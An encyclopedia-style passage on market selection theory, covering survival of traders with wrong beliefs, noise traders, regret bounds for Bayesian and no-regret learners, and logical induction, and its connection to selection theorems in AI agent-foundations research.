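Massari showed in 2019 that lucky traders can beat knowledgeable ones when a market has a continuum of traders. His example uses an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Each period someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents before every draw, so they always know the correct probability. Each unskilled trader assumes a probability of red and never changes it, and there is an unskilled trader for every value between 0 and 1. All traders have the same patience and a risk aversion below 1.

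The skilled traders vanish. The fraction of red balls in the urn gradually settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever the value, some unskilled trader has believed in it from the start, and the market eventually rewards that trader. The average of the unskilled traders' beliefs gives every sequence of draws the same probability as the skilled traders' beliefs do, so the two groups tie on accuracy. Saving breaks the tie, because when risk aversion is below 1, people who think prices are wrong save more, and nearly all the unskilled traders think they are. If risk aversion is 0.5, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the unskilled group's falls in proportion to 1/√t.

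The 2006 theorem does not rule this out, because its bound on total resources does not stop a trader who begins with an infinitesimal share from multiplying it without limit here. Prices still become correct, even though everyone who understood the urn has lost, because the urn's contents hardly change after many draws and the lucky trader's fixed belief is by then almost exactly right. In Kogan and colleagues' example, by contrast, the accurate trader won but the price stayed wrong for centuries.

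### Noise traders as a group

Noise traders are people who trade on worthless information. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1991 that they could survive as a group even if each of them was bound to fall behind. In their model, noise traders underestimate the risks specific to particular assets, take more of them, and earn higher expected returns. A few lucky ones then get rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth.

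The double-or-nothing bet with a 2/3 chance of winning illustrates the argument. A million people follow the Kelly rule and stake one third of their wealth each round. Another million follow the same rule but think the chance is 5/6, so they stake two thirds. Each person's outcomes are independent of everyone else's. Expected wealth grows by 22% a round for the overconfident group and 11% for the accurate one, and in groups this large, total wealth stays close to its expected value for some time. After 40 rounds, the overconfident group has about 45 times as much as the accurate one.

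Blume and Easley reply that De Long and his co-authors take two limits in the wrong order. If the number of traders goes to infinity first, each group's average wealth equals its expected wealth at every date, and the noise traders can end up richer. If time goes to infinity first, every noise trader in a finite group vanishes, however large the group is. Real markets have finitely many traders, so the second order is the relevant one.

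In the example, the overconfident group's expected wealth comes mostly from people who win about 10 rounds in every 11. By round 80, a group of a million probably contains nobody with such a record, and doubling the group delays this by only about four rounds. Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but a large group of noise traders can do very well before then.

### Traders who learn from prices

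*The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) shows that if traders partly trust the market, selection can make prices more accurate in the long run than any trader's own opinion. In the paper's model, each trader's forecast is a weighted average of the market's probability and the trader's own fixed opinion.

In their example, a state has a true probability of 0.5, and two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility hold fixed opinions of 0.4 and 0.7. If both ignored the market, the first would take over and the price would settle at 0.4. If each instead puts a weight of 0.8 on the market's probability and 0.2 on their own opinion, wealth moves back and forth between them. When the first trader owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.4, so the first forecasts about 0.40 and the second about 0.46. The second is more accurate and gains wealth. When the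 second owns nearly everything, the forecasts are about 0.64 and 0.70, and the first gains. At a price of 0.4875, the forecasts are 0.47 and 0.53, which are equally accurate. The price keeps fluctuating around that value, and on average it is more accurate than either fixed opinion.

As the weight traders put on their own opinions approaches zero, the price becomes almost exactly right, although this may take a long time. This requires the traders' errors to lie on opposite sides of the truth and both traders to give the market some weight. If the second trader puts a weight of 0.9 on their own opinion, that trader vanishes. If the first trader ignores the market while the second gives it a weight of 0.8, both survive, but the price is no more accurate in the long run than the first trader's opinion.

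### A case for limiting trade

When selection works as the 2006 theorem describes, it ruins traders whose beliefs are wrong. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) ask whether a society should want this. Economists usually favour complete markets because every trade in them makes both sides better off by their own estimates. But two people who bet because they disagree about the odds both expect to gain, and they cannot both be right. Blume and colleagues prove that if traders disagree, no complete-market outcome in which both consume something is Pareto-optimal when judged by the true probabilities, whatever those are.

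They simulate two types of people whose incomes vary at random between 1/3 and 2/3, with one type earning more whenever the other earns less. Each type's true chance of getting the low income is 0.5. One type knows this, and the other puts its own chance at 0.55. With complete markets, the mistaken type's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 in 100 periods. Measured by the true odds, this fall and the added volatility are as bad for the mistaken type as a permanent cut in consumption of about 6%. The mistaken type puts its losses down to bad luck and still expects to end up with everything.

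If people can save and borrow only through a riskless bond, the mistaken type's average consumption rises instead, from 0.492 to 0.526, because their pessimism leads them to save. Blume and colleagues then let each type's belief range from 0.45 to 0.55. In the worst case, the worse-off type's loss is equivalent to about 6.5% of consumption with complete markets and about 0.5% with only the bond.

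Blume and colleagues also consider milder restrictions. A transaction tax slows people's losses but does not guarantee their survival, whereas a borrowing limit caps how much they can lose. Any such restriction also hampers people who want to insure against real risks, and it takes away what accurate traders would win from mistaken ones. In the simulation, those winnings are worth nearly 3% of consumption. Since a regulator does not know the true probabilities either, Blume and colleagues do not claim to have found a rule that makes everyone better off in all circumstances. They recommend judging a restriction by how wide a range of beliefs and true probabilities it would work well under.

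## Use in agent foundations and the 2025 results on learning algorithms

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that studies mathematically what beliefs, goals and decision procedures capable agents are likely to have. One approach is to study the processes that produce agents, such as evolution, the training of machine-learning models and competition for profit. These processes keep some agents and discard others, so a theorem about which ones they keep would also describe the agents that come to exist. John Wentworth called such results "selection theorems" in *Selection Theorems* (2021) and called for more of them.

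Wentworth counts the Kelly rule as a selection theorem. He argues that when agents place a long series of independent bets and can stake everything they own each time, selection will favour those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. He does not mention Blume and Easley, although their theorems test his claim in markets where Kelly bettors trade with others.

### Does selection favour log utility?

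The 1992 theorem supports Wentworth if the Kelly bettors also have correct beliefs and save at least as much as everyone else. Log utility alone is not enough. A Kelly bettor with wrong beliefs loses to anyone who saves as much and puts the right share on each state, even if that person chose the shares out of superstition.

Log utility loses its advantage when traders choose how much to save. Against the mistaken trader who held the price of A at 0.55, an accurate trader with log utility, who is a Kelly bettor, gains 0.005 a period. The bold trader, who is equally patient but has a risk aversion of 0.25, gains 0.020 by saving more. The Kelly bettor therefore falls behind until prices become correct, after which both survive. Both then put 0.6 on A, so an observer who saw only their portfolios would think both were Kelly bettors.

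In a growing economy, lower risk aversion helps a trader survive, so a trader with log utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, vanishes if an equally patient and accurate rival has a risk aversion of 0.5. Wentworth's claim therefore fits a fund that must reinvest all its returns better than it fits a household that decides how much to spend.

### Regret and survival

Most agents have to learn the odds, and Easley and colleagues ask which ways of learning let them survive. They use Blume and Easley's 1992 market model, with traders who all save at the same rate and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. Some traders are Bayesians, and others use no-regret algorithms, which computer scientists designed to perform well without assumptions about what generates the states.

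The measure of performance for these algorithms is regret. Add up the logs of the shares that an investor had put on the states that occurred. Regret is the amount by which this total falls short of the total for the best fixed portfolio, chosen in hindsight. Two traders in the same market face the same best portfolio, so its total cancels when one subtracts their regrets. The wealth-ratio equation of the 1992 model then becomes

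log(wealth of trader 1 / wealth of trader 2) = regret of trader 2 − regret of trader 1 + log(initial wealth ratio).

This holds at every date and for any sequence of states. Suppose A occurs in 62 of 100 periods. The best fixed portfolio puts 0.62 on A. A trader who always put 0.60 on A has a regret of 0.08, and one who always put 0.50 has a regret of 2.91. The difference is 2.82, so if the two began with equal wealth, the first is now about 17 times as rich as the second.

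Easley and colleagues say that a trader survives if their share of wealth stays above some positive level forever. The equation shows that this happens only if the trader's regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. "No-regret" is a much weaker condition, requiring only that regret per period tends to zero, so total regret can still grow forever. The best algorithms for this problem guarantee that total regret grows no faster than a multiple of log T over T periods, and simpler ones guarantee a multiple of √T. The size of the multiple also matters. A trader whose regret is 2 log T doesn't survive against one whose regret is log T, because the ratio of their wealth to the rival's falls in proportion to 1/T.

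Even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best portfolio in hindsight is fitted to the outcomes that happened to occur. With two states, this investor's expected regret levels off at about one half. The Bayesian described earlier, who gives the truth a prior weight of 0.1, has at most log 10 more regret than this investor, and so drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing, even if only logarithmically.

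This resembles the 2006 result that extra parameters put a trader at a disadvantage. One standard no-regret algorithm invests exactly as a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities would. It loses to the Bayesian with a short list of models because it has to estimate probabilities that the other only has to pick from the list.

### When Bayesians lose

The Bayesian's advantage depends on the true model being among those it considers. If the best of those models is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian settles on it and its regret grows in proportion to time. Any no-regret learner then drives the Bayesian out of the market.

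This may take a long time. If the model's probabilities are off by ε, its relative entropy is at least 2ε², and the Bayesian stays ahead until the accumulated error exceeds what the rival loses while learning. The table assumes a true probability of 0.6, a Bayesian who uses 0.59 from the start, and equal initial wealth. The middle column gives the upper bounds that Easley and colleagues derive, without constant factors.

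| Rival's regret beyond that of someone who knows the truth | Bound on the Bayesian's survival time | Periods until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, at log 10 | 1/ε² | about 11,000 |
| ½ log t | 1/ε³ | about 24,000 |
| √t | 1/ε⁴ | about 23 million |

The bound in the second row is generous. Solving for the break-even date gives a time that grows only a little faster than 1/ε².

In one of the paper's simulations, the true probability was 0.7 and the closest of the Bayesian's three models was 0.8. The rival used a no-regret algorithm that favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 periods, but in the second half of a million-period run the rival held almost all of it. The rival had the true probability among its three options, so the simulation shows how a trader does when its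 list omits the truth, rather than how well an algorithm does with no list.

A Bayesian whose list of models includes the true one can also fail by updating carelessly. Easley and colleagues consider a learner with one true model and one false one. Each period, a fair coin decides whether the learner gives the new observation slightly too much weight and past evidence slightly too little, or the reverse. The errors average zero, yet the learner never settles on the true model.

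The gambler who staked too much was ruined for the same reason. Each period, the weight of past evidence is multiplied by either 1 − η or 1 + η, where η is the size of the error. One error in each direction multiplies the weight by 1 − η², which is less than 1, so the weight typically shrinks towards zero although its average stays the same. With errors of 5%, evidence from 1,000 periods ago typically retains about 29% of its weight. If the errors affected only new observations, they would average out and the learner would converge. Because they also affect old evidence, regret grows in proportion to time. The theorem doesn't give the rate, but it should be very low for small errors, since the learner still retains much of its past evidence.

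Bayesians also adapt slowly if the world changes. Suppose the probability of A is 0.6 for 1,000 periods and then drops to 0.4, and the Bayesian is considering both models. By then, the log odds in favour of 0.6 are about 81. New evidence reduces them by 0.08 a period, so it takes roughly another 1,000 periods before the Bayesian favours 0.4.

Easley and colleagues propose a fix for this. After each update in period t, the learner adds 1/t² to the weight of every model and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With this change, the log odds in the example never get much above 14 in the first 1,000 periods, and the learner recovers in about 170 periods. The additions have a finite sum, so if nothing changes, they increase regret by only a bounded amount. With a fixed number of changes, regret grows logarithmically.

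Their second repair is for when the truth is not on the learner's list. The learner invests as a Bayesian but also simulates a no-regret algorithm, and switches to it permanently if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind. The gap that triggers the switch grows slightly faster than √t, so a Bayesian whose list includes the truth is very unlikely to switch by mistake. Total regret grows no faster than about √T even in the worst case.

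This safeguard keeps average regret low, but in a market it can take effect long after the learner is ruined. Suppose that the true probability of a state is 0.6, the best of ten equally weighted models puts it at 0.5, the horizon is 10 million periods, and every portfolio puts at least 0.1 on each state. By the paper's formula, the switch comes after about 1.2 million periods. By then, the learner's wealth relative to the no-regret algorithm's has fallen by a factor of about e^24,700.

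### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) also does without a true probability distribution, and uses a market to model a single reasoner. The goal was to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

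In their framework, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day and must buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so the price acts as the reasoner's probability. A separate process slowly produces proofs. The traders are computer programs whose time to compute each day's trades can grow only polynomially with the number of days.

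Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses stop growing on the day the proof appears, and after that it is sure to gain 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

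The paper proves that a computer can produce such prices. The algorithm considers more and more traders, and makes a copy of each one for every possible whole-dollar budget. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than the copy has left, counting past winnings. A copy stops trading once its original strategy would have used up the budget. The algorithm then adds up all the trades, weighting those of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2, and it would exploit the market if any single trader could.

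Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing in any world. Such prices exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. Otherwise no price would work for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents", since traders could profit by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. The allowed gain halves every day, so the combined trader never makes more than $1 in total.

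As in Blume and Easley's markets, successful traders can move prices more as their winnings accumulate, and losing traders eventually have no influence. But the price is not an average of the traders' forecasts, and traders need not have forecasts. A trader that notices different prices for a sentence and its double negation can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without any idea whether the sentence is true. Winnings come from the reasoner who sets the prices, and the theorem describes those prices rather than which traders end up rich.

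The guarantee is also weaker. With a true probability distribution, relative entropy determines how fast an inaccurate trader loses. Logical induction has no such distribution, and its criterion requires only that no trader gain without limit while risking a limited amount. The weights allow trader k with a budget of b dollars to win up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from day k onwards. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can give the time it takes for the prices of provable sentences to get close to 1. They present the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, not intended for practical use.

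Garrabrant and colleagues do not cite Blume and Easley, but they note that their treatment of beliefs as market prices closely resembles that of a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on prediction markets with Kelly bettors. Wentworth later extended Garrabrant and colleagues' result, and reports that every logical inductor behaves like a market, even if it was not designed as one. As far as these works show, agent foundations and economics reached similar ideas in parallel.

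### What the results imply about values

Wentworth hopes that selection theorems will reveal important properties of human values. The 2006 theorem offers little help with this, because a trader's utility in the model depends on how much they consume, not on what they consume. If one trader spends their wealth on yachts and another spends it on hospitals, and they are equally patient and accurate, neither drives out the other.

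Patience is the exception, because it is a value. Someone who would rather fund hospitals now than save to give more later has a lower discount factor, and loses wealth to more patient traders. Suppose two traders have log utility and the same beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other 0.98. The less patient trader's wealth, relative to the other's, halves about every 22 periods. That trader has made no mistake by their own standards, since they wanted to spend early.

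The same reasoning might extend to selection without tradable wealth, such as the training of AI models. Training rewards performance on particular tasks, so it does not favor either of two models that would do equally well on all of them, even if they would pursue different goals elsewhere. A model's competence would then be weak evidence about its goals, just as a person's wealth is weak evidence about what they will buy.

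Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves something similar about an agent's knowledge. In his tests, an agent must choose between two bets on how its environment will behave. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable success rate, as a fraction of that rate. If the bets succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, regret is 0.75 times the probability of choosing the worse one, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 chooses wrongly less than 7% of the time. If an agent can observe its environment fully and has low average regret over many such tests, its choices can be used to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Accuracy can therefore be selected for without any transfer of wealth. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that the tasks never test.

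The comparison is weaker for values, because traders with very different goals all want more money, and what they finally buy with it has no effect on their bets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that coherence theorems, which show that agents who avoid certain losses act as if they maximise expected utility, need a further assumption to reveal anything about goals, such as the existence of a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. In training there may be no such resource, and the score can depend directly on what the model tries to achieve. A model that pursued the wrong end in a training task would often score badly, and training would change it. So the lack of any conclusion about values in the 2006 theorem is no evidence that training leaves them unchanged, except for goals that never affect the behaviour being scored.

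Competition also works differently when success does not compound. Easley and colleagues point out that in auctions and online retail, payoffs often add up from one period to the next instead of multiplying. A slow learner then earns less than a fast one but does not face extinction. If sellers reinvest their profits, or if past results determine future budgets, an equation like the one linking regret to wealth may apply again. An AI system that could use its earnings to buy more computing power would be closer to this compounding case than a model in training is.
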